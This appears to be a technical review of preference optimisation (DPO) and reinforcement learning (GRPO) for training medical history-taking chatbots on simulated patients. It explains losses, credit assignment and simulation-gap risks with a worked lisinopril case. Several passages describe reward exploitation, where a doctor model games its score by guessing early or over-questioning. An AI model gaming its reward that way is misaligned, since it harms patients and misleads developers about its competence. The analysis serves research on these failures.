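# Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning for multi-turn clinical dialogue, and the risks of training on synthetic patients

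## Why a medical consultation is hard to train for

A doctor takes a medical history by asking about a patient's symptoms, medicines and past illnesses until the doctor knows enough to make a diagnosis or choose a next step. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can hold such a conversation, and developers now train some of them specifically for it. In most of this training, one language model plays the doctor and another takes the place of a real patient. The training reinforces whatever the doctor model did in consultations that scored well. Two common methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), come from the general training of chatbots and reasoning models, where a model usually has to produce one good reply, whereas in a consultation it has to ask a good series of questions and stop at the right time.

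Suppose a 33-year-old woman tells an online clinic that her lips are swollen. The swelling began late last night and is getting worse. She has no hives or itching and reports no new foods. When the doctor asks what medicines she takes, she says only "a blood pressure pill". The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago, and it is causing the swelling. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that can make the lips, tongue and throat swell. She needs to stop taking it, go to an emergency department in case her airway narrows, and change to a drug of another class. The doctor can't conclude any of this from "a blood pressure pill", because most other blood pressure drugs rarely cause this swelling.

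The woman is fictional. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, used a language model to write her case, one of about 57,000 they generated to train a medical chatbot at Google. Her symptoms, history and diagnosis make up the hidden case. The simulated patient, here another language model, answers from the hidden case under instructions about what to hold back. For example, it may name the drug only if the doctor asks for its name or class; "anything else I should know?" is not enough. The doctor model, called the policy in the field's formulas, is the language model being trained, and it has to draw out the hidden case.

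### Asking or deciding

At each turn, the doctor model receives the opening complaint and the questions and answers so far. It then either asks another question or ends the consultation with a diagnosis or an action, such as sending the patient to hospital. *Note2Chat* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes history taking as a partially observable sequential decision process. The model has information about only part of the patient's condition, and each decision affects the information available for the next one, since the answer depends on the question.

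The value of a question therefore changes as the conversation goes on. Asking for the name of a pill nearly settles the diagnosis for the woman above, but it is useless with a patient who takes none. One measure of a question's value is information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the hidden case. This measure is incomplete, because a question that may seldom change the diagnosis can still be essential for safety. For example, a careful doctor would ask the woman early on whether she can breathe and swallow normally. She probably can, but trouble with either would be a red flag, meaning a finding that signals a possible emergency or serious disease.

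In medicine, ending a consultation too soon is called premature closure. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines it as committing to a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. A doctor model does this if it reads "swollen lips", concludes that the woman has a food allergy and stops there. *CLIMB* (2026), a test built around patients with several diseases at once, uses a slightly different definition from a 2005 study of diagnostic errors by Graber and colleagues, in which the doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives once a first diagnosis has come up. By that definition, a model can ask a dozen more questions and still have closed prematurely if every question pursues its first diagnosis.

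*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has had a headache for three weeks. One questioner immediately thinks of migraine or tension, asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension-type headache. Another asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision, and finds giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated. Both conversations include several questions, so counting questions would not distinguish them.

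Asking too many questions is also a fault. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, note that unnecessary questions cause delay and burden the patient. In an emergency, the delay is itself dangerous. The right time to stop differs from patient to patient, and comes when further answers are unlikely to change the action enough to justify the added delay and burden.

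A correct diagnosis does not prove that the model stopped asking questions at the right moment. Suppose a woman says she takes "a blood pressure pill" and the doctor model blames lisinopril for her symptoms. The model is right about her but would be wrong about the next patient, who takes amlodipine. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, call such successes lucky guesses and treat deciding to answer as separate from knowing the answer. In each case, they mark the earliest point at which the evidence rules out every listed alternative, and they count any earlier diagnosis as premature, even if it is correct.

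### What an exam leaves out

Language models answer medical exam questions very well, but this does not show that they can take a good history. An exam question about the woman with swollen lips would describe a patient with high blood pressure who began lisinopril two weeks ago and now has swelling of both lips, and would ask for the cause. The examiner has already done the history taking by selecting the few facts that matter from everything in her life. *KlinikeBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated clinical encounters, points out that self-contained cases like this do not test whether a model could have obtained the information.

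Exams also reward committing to an answer. Handler and colleagues observe that a multiple-choice test normally assumes that one option is correct and gives credit for choosing it. A model that habitually answers on little evidence therefore loses few marks.

General chatbot training may encourage the same habit. Developers commonly show human annotators a conversation and ask them to rank several possible next replies. A clarifying question helps only after the user has answered it, one turn later. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators therefore prefer a complete answer that assumes too much over a question that looks incomplete. This is a conjecture, and they studied general factual questions rather than medicine. Their remedy is to continue the conversation past the question and judge the question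 by the result. Much of the training of doctor models uses the same idea.

### From imitation to trial and score

Developers usually start by training a general language model to imitate example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives a consultation up to one of the doctor's turns, and training raises the probability of the words the doctor used in that turn. In *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 consultations for this stage of training their model, DoctorAgent-RL. SFT can teach the form of a consultation, including the vocabulary, the usual order of questions and the diagnosis at the end.

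Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives poor guidance on when to stop asking questions. If the doctor in an example transcript made a diagnosis after the eighth answer, the transcript doesn't show what would have happened after the fourth, or what a ninth question might have revealed. The model simply learns to copy the stopping point. The example also assigns no penalty to asking a question or making a wrong diagnosis, so, as Murphy and Saenz put it, SFT does not directly optimise the trade-off between more evidence and a decision. Liévin and colleagues go further, arguing that supervision of single turns cannot teach a model when to move on from history taking. That is probably too strong, since a model can learn a sensible stopping habit from sensible doctors. But that habit fits the example conversations, whereas in use the model has to continue conversations that its own earlier questions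 have shaped, sometimes badly.

Examples written by language models have a further problem. Zhou and colleagues warn that in these dialogues the patient reliably gives a relevant answer to each of the doctor's questions, which seldom happens in practice, and that the doctor sometimes relies on symptoms the patient has not yet mentioned.

For these reasons, developers add a stage in which the doctor model learns from comparisons between its own attempts. DPO uses preference pairs, each made up of two replies or two entire consultations for the same case, with one marked as better. It makes the better one more probable relative to the worse, without a separate reward model to predict scores. Zhou and colleagues, for example, run 15 consultations for each case, score them, and pair high-scoring consultations with low-scoring ones. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the doctor model makes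 several attempts at one case and each is scored. Training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it.

Much then depends on how the consultation is scored. An outcome reward is based on the final diagnosis or action, sometimes with a penalty for each question. It is simple, but it makes credit assignment difficult. If the woman with swollen lips gets the right diagnosis after twelve questions, the reward at the end does not identify the question about the pill as the one that mattered. A turn-level reward scores an individual question or reply, for example by its information gain. For a rubric reward, a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) assesses the consultation against a list of criteria, such as whether the doctor asked about allergies.

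Any of these scores allows reward exploitation, in which the model raises its score through behaviour that the score was not meant to encourage. For example, a penalty for each question may push a doctor model towards asking one question and then guessing the most common disease, while a bonus for gathering information may lead it to question the patient excessively.

### Practice on artificial patients

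To compare several attempts at one case, a developer needs a patient who can repeat the same consultation many times without remembering the earlier attempts, which no real patient can do. A recorded consultation is little help, because it contains answers only to the questions its doctor asked. If that doctor never asked which pill the patient took, the recording has no answer for a doctor model that does ask. A simulated patient can answer from the case details, which are hidden from the doctor model. The method in *PCQC* (2026) uses a simulated patient to try several candidate questions from the same point in a consultation, compares the results, and continues with only one of the questions.

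Privacy and cost both lead developers to use synthetic conversations. Records of real medical conversations are scarce and sensitive, so Zhou and colleagues built dialogues from hospital notes instead. Medical schools pay actors to play patients, and Liévin and colleagues present their simulator as an alternative that can scale up for model training. Even a large set of recordings may be inadequate. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had 98,919 transcripts of American clinic visits for training AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google. The transcripts covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, and they were full of interruptions and implicit references. In simulation, each round of training drew on 5,230 conditions.

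Artificial patients predate today's language models. After earlier work by Tang and colleagues (2016) and Kao and colleagues (2018), Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, used reinforcement learning to train a system that picked symptoms from a fixed list and asked about them. A rule-based program that played the patient answered true, false or not sure. The system gained 44 points for a correct diagnosis, lost 22 for a failed dialogue and lost one for each turn. AMIE, first described in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), used free conversation instead of a fixed list and learned by self-play. The same model acted as patient, doctor and critic, and the developers repeatedly fine-tuned it on the dialogues it had revised after criticism.

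Synthetic interaction data are consultations in which a model wrote or acted the patient, the doctor or both. A doctor model trained on them may adapt to the simulated patients it practises on. If the simulated patient lists all its symptoms in response to an open question, training does not encourage the doctor model to ask anything more specific. If the patient reveals a fact only in response to one exact question, the doctor model will tend to ask everyone that question, which is useful for learning the names of medicines but may waste time for other facts. A higher training score can therefore mean that the model has become better with patients or better with the program that plays them, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. The simulation gap is the difference between performance with simulated patients and performance with real ones.

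Tu and colleagues concede that their simulated patients did not cover the full range of backgrounds, personalities and motivations. In AMIE's self-play, one model also played every part. In *ResidencyRL*, models from Google's Gemini family wrote the cases, played both doctor and patient, and graded the result. A mistaken assumption about how patients talk could pass from the case to the conversation to the score, with no independent check to catch it.

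### Kinds of evidence

In studies of these methods, more control means less resemblance to real consultations. Mathematical analysis of DPO and GRPO can show what each method reinforces under stated assumptions, but not how large the effect will be in a working system. Researchers can measure effects in artificial environments where the best policy is known. Murphy and Saenz build small clinical tasks in which they set the hidden state, the penalty for each question and the value of each action, so they can compute the best way of questioning and measure how far a trained model departs from it. Real consultations have no known best policy for comparison. These tasks can reveal a fault in a training method, but they cannot establish that a model is fit for use with patients, and Murphy and Saenz do not offer them for that purpose.

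Experiments that train a doctor model on preference pairs, or by reinforcement learning against simulated patients, use richer cases and free conversation. They can show whether a method improves on the original model. But when the test patients come from the same simulator as the training patients, part of any improvement may come from the model adapting to that simulator.

Audits check the simulator's answers against the hidden case or against the way human patients talk. Comparisons of training data keep the method fixed and change the consultations, which is the most direct way to find out how synthetic data affect a model.

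Physicians can also read and rate the consultations, and may notice a missed red flag that no rubric listed. But if a program played the patient, they are still rating a conversation with a program. Measuring the simulation gap requires real patients, which means losing the control that made simulation attractive. A real patient can tell their story for the first time only once, so two doctor models can't both start fresh with the same person.

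## How DPO and GRPO learn from a whole consultation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. DPO and GRPO both train the model by changing these probabilities. This is harder with a consultation than with a single reply, because the patient writes part of the consultation and feedback usually comes only at the end.

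### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l)\big), \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

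Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT. The ratio $q(y)$ is above 1 if training has made that reply more probable than it is under the reference. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

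The formula is the solution to a reinforcement learning problem, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The problem is to earn as much reward $r(x,y)$ as possible, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divides by a number $Z(x)$, the partition function, so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives

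$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons, sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. This avoids computing $Z(x)$, which would require summing over every reply the model could write.

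### From one reply to many turns

Let $a_h$ be the doctor's turn number $h$, $o_h$ the patient's answer to it, and $s_h$ everything said beforehand. The probability of a consultation is the doctor model's probabilities for its own turns multiplied by the patient's probabilities for the answers. The patient's share is the same whether the trained model or the reference model is asking, so it cancels in each ratio. Only the doctor's turns remain:

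$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^w\mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^w\mid s_h^w)} - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^l\mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^l\mid s_h^l)}\right)$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the numbers of doctor turns in the two consultations. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derived this loss in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* for models that alternate between writing code and reading its output. Using only a check of the final answer to label the pairs, they raised the score of a small Google model, Gemma-1.1-it-7B, from 77.5% to 83.9% on a set of school maths problems.

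Code normally gives the same output each time, whereas a patient may answer the same question in several ways. Xiong and colleagues show why this matters by splitting the true score $u$ of a conversation into three parts:

$$u = \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big[V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V(s_{h+1})\Big]$$

$V(s)$, the value of position $s$, is how well the best policy can expect to do from there. DPO trains the first part. The second part is the value of the opening position, which cancels because both consultations start in the same place. The third part is luck, which compares the value after the answer that came back with the average value ($\mathbb{E}$) over all the answers that might have come back. Luck is zero when the answers come from running code, but not when they come from a human or another language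 model. Xiong and colleagues state that the loss is then biased and does not lead to the best policy. The error can be larger when the answers vary more.

For example, the doctor model might attempt the case of the woman with swollen lips twice, asking both times what medicines she takes. The simulated patient answers "lisinopril" the first time and "a blood pressure pill" the second. The first consultation ends in the right diagnosis. In the second, the doctor model asks for the name of the pill, the patient can't remember it, and the consultation runs out of turns. The first consultation is therefore labelled as preferred. DPO then makes the doctor model less likely to ask for the name after a vague answer, though that was probably the best question available.

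A program that always gives the same answer in the same case would remove only some of this luck. Patients with different diseases can open with the same complaint, so the doctor model still can't predict with certainty how the patient will answer its questions.

Xiong and colleagues suggested training a second network to estimate $V$ and using the estimate to correct each comparison for luck. They left this to future research and noted that it makes DPO harder to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning. DPO would also lose much of its simplicity.

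### One label, two lengths

The label covers the whole consultation. Training pushes up the probability of every doctor turn in the preferred consultation and pushes down that of every doctor turn in the rejected one, all with the same weight. If both consultations begin with the same questions and answers, the effects of those shared turns cancel. After the first difference, a pointless question in the preferred consultation counts as much as the decisive one.

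The two consultations usually differ in length as well. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) study this in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. In their analysis, each turn has its own partition function, which depends on the conversation so far. The two conversations soon diverge, so their partition functions do not cancel. They therefore change the penalty to compare how often the trained and reference models reach each combination of situation and action, rather than the probabilities the models assign to each reply. This makes the partition function a single constant, but a twelve-turn consultation still contains more copies of it than a five-turn one, so they also normalise each total for length.

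Their final loss, called DMPO, looks like the multi-turn loss above except that each turn has a weight. For turn $t$ of $T$, counting from zero, the weight is

$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With eight turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first turn has a weight of 1, the fourth 0.52 and the last 0.08. Shi and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the later turns of their rejected examples were often noisy. In a consultation, however, the last turn is the diagnosis or the decision to send the patient to hospital, and it would count least.

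The DMPO paper tests the method on simulated shopping, science and household tasks. With Llama-2-7B-Chat and noisy rejected examples, DMPO's average reward on the shopping task was 0.666, against 0.641 for DPO. On familiar household tasks, DMPO's average reward was lower than DPO's, at 0.433 against 0.474. The paper describes DMPO as an approximation.

It is not clear that length alone does any harm. In the derivation by Xiong and colleagues, if the answers are predictable, each turn's normalising term cancels against part of the previous turn, leaving only the shared first term, however long the conversations are. Shi and colleagues found that DPO's performance fell rapidly as the rejected examples grew longer, but those examples contained repeated actions and meaningless words, and the longer ones probably contained more of both.

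*SDPO* (2025), which applies DPO to social conversation, criticises the length normalisation in DMPO as lacking a rigorous proof. It instead finds the turn where the rejected conversation went wrong and compares segments of equal length from the two conversations, which narrows the blame to a few turns. In a medical consultation, that turn would be hard to identify if the error was a question the doctor never asked.

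When the pairs stay fixed, DPO also gives the doctor model no feedback on questions that appear in none of the consultations, even if training makes the model more likely to ask them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared training on answers from the original model with training on answers from the current one, using a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. The two worked about equally well early in training, but answers from the current model were clearly better later on, once it differed more from the original. Developers can get some of this benefit with DPO by repeatedly collecting new pairs from the current model, as Xiong and colleagues did.

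### When the preferred reply becomes less probable

DPO can also lower the probability of the replies it is supposed to encourage, because its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. Suppose a model gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.20, and training lowers these to 0.20 and 0.05. The loss falls because the ratio has risen from 1.5 to 4. All other replies together now have a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.50, and the loss does not control which of them gained.

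Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained three small models on single prompts with one-word answers to rule out other explanations. In the pairs they report, the largest drop in the preferred word's probability averaged between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

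*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected replies also fell sharply on test data. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step raises a reply's probability if the reply actually wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if the reply wins less often.

Razin and colleagues report that displacement is worse when the model represents the two replies in similar ways internally. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the loss of refusals better than adding an imitation term to the loss function. This is a problem for consultations, because the pairs that best show which question mattered are those that differ in a single question, and these are also the most likely to be too similar. If a developer trains a model to prefer "Go to the emergency department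 now" to "Go to the emergency department if it gets worse", probability could in principle move to "Wait and see". Razin and colleagues did not study medical conversations, so it is not known how often this happens in them, but developers can easily check whether the probability of the preferred consultations has fallen.

### The GRPO objective

In GRPO, each of the doctor model's $G$ attempts at a case receives a score $R_i$. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per maths problem; Murphy and Saenz used eight per clinical case. The advantage of a consultation is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

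$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training then raises the following objective, averaged over cases:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

The index $t$ runs over all the tokens in consultation $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the token. Training pushes this ratio up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. The clip limits the size of the step. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good consultation by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further.

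The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens that the doctor model wrote and 0 for the patient's. The patient's tokens are left out of the probability ratio and the objective, but they stay in the context, so the doctor model still reads the patient's answers before its next question. Without the mask, a good score would also train the doctor model to predict the patient's words, such as "lisinopril", which it did not choose. Murphy and Saenz mask their simulated patient for this reason. *Search-R1* (2025) applies the same kind of mask to web pages that a search engine returns to a model, and *ReToolSQL* (2026) applies it to the contents of a database.

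Even with the mask, training still depends on the simulated patient, because the patient's answers affect which questions come next and how the consultation scores. Any quirk of the simulated patient can therefore influence the doctor model through the reward.

*DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) leave it out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that the penalty is meant to keep a model in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a fixed rule for checking maths answers is not limited to such a region. There is more reason to keep the penalty for a doctor model, because a judge model and a simulated patient can both become unreliable when consultations start to look unfamiliar.

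### The same credit for every question

The following example uses invented scores for four attempts at the case of the woman with swollen lips.

| Consultation | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about her pets, then for the name of the pill; blames lisinopril and sends her to hospital | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| Reaches the same result after several more questions | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| Blames a food allergy but sends her to hospital | 0.2 | −0.73 |
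| Asks whether she can breathe normally, blames a food allergy and tells her to stay at home | 0.0 | −1.21 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, dividing by the number of consultations, is 0.41. Every token the doctor model wrote in the first consultation has the same advantage, +1.21, so the useless question about pets gets as much credit as the question about the pill. In the fourth consultation, the sensible question about breathing has an advantage of −1.21 because bad advice followed it.

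This is the credit assignment problem as it appears in GRPO, and Murphy and Saenz describe it in the same way. Training on many groups of consultations can reduce the problem. If the question about pets turns up equally often in good and bad consultations, the updates for and against it will roughly cancel, while the question about the pill will be reinforced because it turns up mostly in good ones. But this requires a lot of consultations, and it fails if a useless question tends to accompany success for some other reason. For example, a doctor model with a thorough style may ask about both pets and the pill.

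*DeepSeekMath* contained a partial remedy. In its process supervision, a second model scores each step of a solution, and the advantage of a token is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on, so a step gets no credit for earlier ones. On maths problems, this worked better than a single final score. *PiCA* (2026), which studies search agents, trains a model to identify pivotal steps and adds rewards for them to the reward for the final result. Both approaches depend on a reliable score for a single step, which is hard to define for a medical question.

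### Biases from length and spread

Two of the divisions in the GRPO formulas have side effects. One divides each consultation's contribution to the objective by its number of doctor tokens, so padding a failed consultation reduces the penalty on each token. Suppose two failed consultations both have an advantage of −1, and the doctor model wrote 50 tokens in one and 400 in the other. The penalty per token is 0.02 in the first and 0.0025 in the second. Among successful consultations, short ones get more reinforcement per token.

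Liu and colleagues identified this bias while studying why models write increasingly long solutions during maths training, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. In their experiments with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO kept lengthening answers after the reward had stopped improving much. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes both divisions. It prevented the runaway growth and made wrong answers considerably shorter. They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and found the length bias in all of them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about GRPO and traced much of the extra length to training on incorrect answers.

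These studies concern mathematics. In a consultation, the same arithmetic would reinforce quick successes more strongly than longer, more careful ones, because each question has less weight in a long consultation. For the same reason, it would penalise long, rambling failures less. The token count includes any reasoning that the model writes before its questions, so a model could weaken a penalty by writing more reasoning, without asking the patient anything more.

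Dr. GRPO corrects the length bias by dividing by a constant. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that each token counts equally (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers are getting longer and accuracy isn't improving. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that Dr. GRPO also drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a developer who adopts the whole method changes three things at once.

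The other division is by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues argue that it gives too much weight to cases where nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate the exact size of this effect in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, assuming that each attempt is either right or wrong. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are right, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and the overall update in GRPO is proportional to it. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its update is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. With eight attempts, a group with seven successes and one failure therefore has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. The division increases the relative weight of lopsided groups, but they still count for less than evenly split ones.

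Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. In a simplified simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled, and a developer may want that for rare emergencies. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division raised its main score by 0.06 on average.

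Neither version learns from a group whose attempts all score the same. If a doctor model recognises an emergency in 5% of its attempts, a group of eight will contain no success about two-thirds of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at that success rate, a group needs 69 attempts to provide 95% of the learning signal of a very large group. DAPO discards groups with identical scores and samples more, which saves computation on the update but does not make a rare success more likely.

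Dividing by the standard deviation can cause a different problem when each question carries a penalty. Suppose all four attempts at a case are correct and earn 1 point, less 0.03 for each question, the penalty Murphy and Saenz use. Attempts with two, three, three and four questions score 0.94, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.88. The standard deviation is only 0.021, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Asking two fewer questions therefore makes a larger difference in advantage than giving the right diagnosis instead of the dangerous advice in the table above. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.03, 0, 0 and −0.03. This is only arithmetic, but it shows how GRPO could train a model to ask fewer questions in cases it already handles well, and to drop some that matter for the next patient.

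### Information gain and decision value

To reward individual questions, Murphy and Saenz use information gain, which they calculate from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If $H_t$ is the entropy over the patient's possible conditions after answer $t$, the credit for that question is

$$\Phi_t = H_{t-1} - H_t.$$

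They add these credits, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the reward during training. The credits are for reducing uncertainty, which is different from improving the decision. The calculations below use invented numbers.

Suppose 10% of patients with a certain complaint have an emergency, and the doctor model can ask about a red flag. Of the patients with an emergency, 90% say yes (the question's sensitivity), and 80% of the others say no (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, 90 of the 100 with an emergency and 180 of the 900 without one say yes. A "yes" therefore raises the probability of an emergency from 10% to 33%, and a "no" lowers it to 1.4%.

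Before the question, the entropy is 0.33 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It falls to 0.07 after a "no" and rises to 0.64 after a "yes", because a probability of 33% leaves much more uncertainty than one of 10%. On average the question reduces entropy by about 0.10 nats, but the credit for a particular patient is +0.25 for a "no" and −0.31 for a "yes", so the doctor model loses credit when it finds a sign of danger.

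Suppose a missed emergency carries a penalty of 10 and a needless referral to hospital carries a penalty of 1. Without the question, the best policy is to refer everyone, for an average penalty of 0.90 per patient; sending everyone home would average 1.00. With the question, the doctor model refers patients who say yes and sends the rest home. Among 1,000 patients, this produces 180 needless referrals and 10 missed emergencies, for an average penalty of 0.28. The decision value of the question is the difference, 0.62, so the question is worth asking if the penalty for asking it is below 0.62.

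A question can also have high information gain but no decision value. If a patient has one of two equally likely viruses, a question that identifies the virus has an information gain of 0.69 nats, nearly seven times that of the question about the red flag. But if both viruses are treated with rest and fluids, the answer doesn't change the advice.

Adding up the credits over a consultation reveals another limitation:

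$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi_t = (H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - H_2) + \dots + (H_{T-1} - H_T) = H_0 - H_T$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the uncertainty at the beginning and at the end, regardless of the order of the questions or how many were useless. Murphy and Saenz add this total to the score of the whole consultation, and GRPO then gives every token in that consultation the same advantage. The added credit can change which consultations score higher, but it does not single out the useful questions within a consultation.

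All attempts at one case also start with the same $H_0$, so subtracting the group's average removes it and only the final entropy matters. If a patient has the emergency and would say yes to the red-flag question, a consultation that asks it and immediately sends her to hospital ends with an entropy of 0.64. One that refers her without asking anything ends at 0.33 and gets the larger bonus. If the doctor model keeps asking questions after the "yes" until the probability of an emergency reaches 95%, the entropy falls to 0.20 and the total credit becomes positive, at 0.13. The bonus therefore favours further questions when the right action may already be clear and delay may be dangerous. The red-flag question still gains credit on average over all patients, so training encourages the model to ask it, but the incentive is worst in emergencies.

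Murphy and Saenz do not claim that their credit leaves the best policy unchanged, and they warn that a large $\lambda$ can encourage too many questions. One alternative is to reward a question's expected gain, calculated before the answer is known, which is never negative. Rewarding the question's decision value is better. Both require the probability of each answer for each condition, and decision value also requires a cost for each mistake. The designer sets these numbers in an artificial environment, but someone has to estimate them in a free conversation.

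## Experiments where the best questions are known

Murphy and Saenz built three clinical tasks for which a program can compute the best questions and the best time to stop, and they trained a small language model on them with several versions of GRPO. With an outcome reward, the average score rose in all three tasks while the model asked fewer questions. In two of the tasks, it also did worse with high-risk patients. The fall in questions is clear, but the harm to high-risk patients is less certain because the main experiment included only two such patients.

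### Three artificial tasks

In the refill task, a patient wants a refill of either a blood pressure drug, such as lisinopril, or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The doctor model can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function or dehydration, before it approves, changes or refuses the refill, or passes the case on. In the acute diagnosis task, an adult has chest or abdominal pain. The doctor model can ask about 18 findings, and its possible decisions range from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In the dosing task, a patient may be at risk of clots, bleeding or both. The doctor model can ask about six findings before it chooses no treatment, a reduced dose or a full dose of a blood thinner.

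The simulated patient is a rule-based program. Each finding is either present or absent for the whole case, and the program looks up the one the doctor model requests. The doctor model names the finding in a fixed format, so neither side has to interpret wording, and the patient never gives a vague answer like "a blood pressure pill".

The score for a case is

$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n,$$

where $\mu$ is the patient's hidden condition, $a$ is the decision, $n$ is the number of questions and $U$ is a table of values that Murphy and Saenz wrote by hand. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81.

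The best policy asks another question only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than 0.03. For one adult with chest pain, it asks about a blood marker of heart damage, signs of poor blood supply on a heart tracing, severe breathlessness and low blood pressure. All four are present, so it chooses emergency treatment and scores 0.83. Murphy and Saenz deliberately made emergency treatment depend on several findings, so a model that stops at an intermediate decision, such as admitting the patient to hospital, can do adequately on common cases and fail in emergencies.

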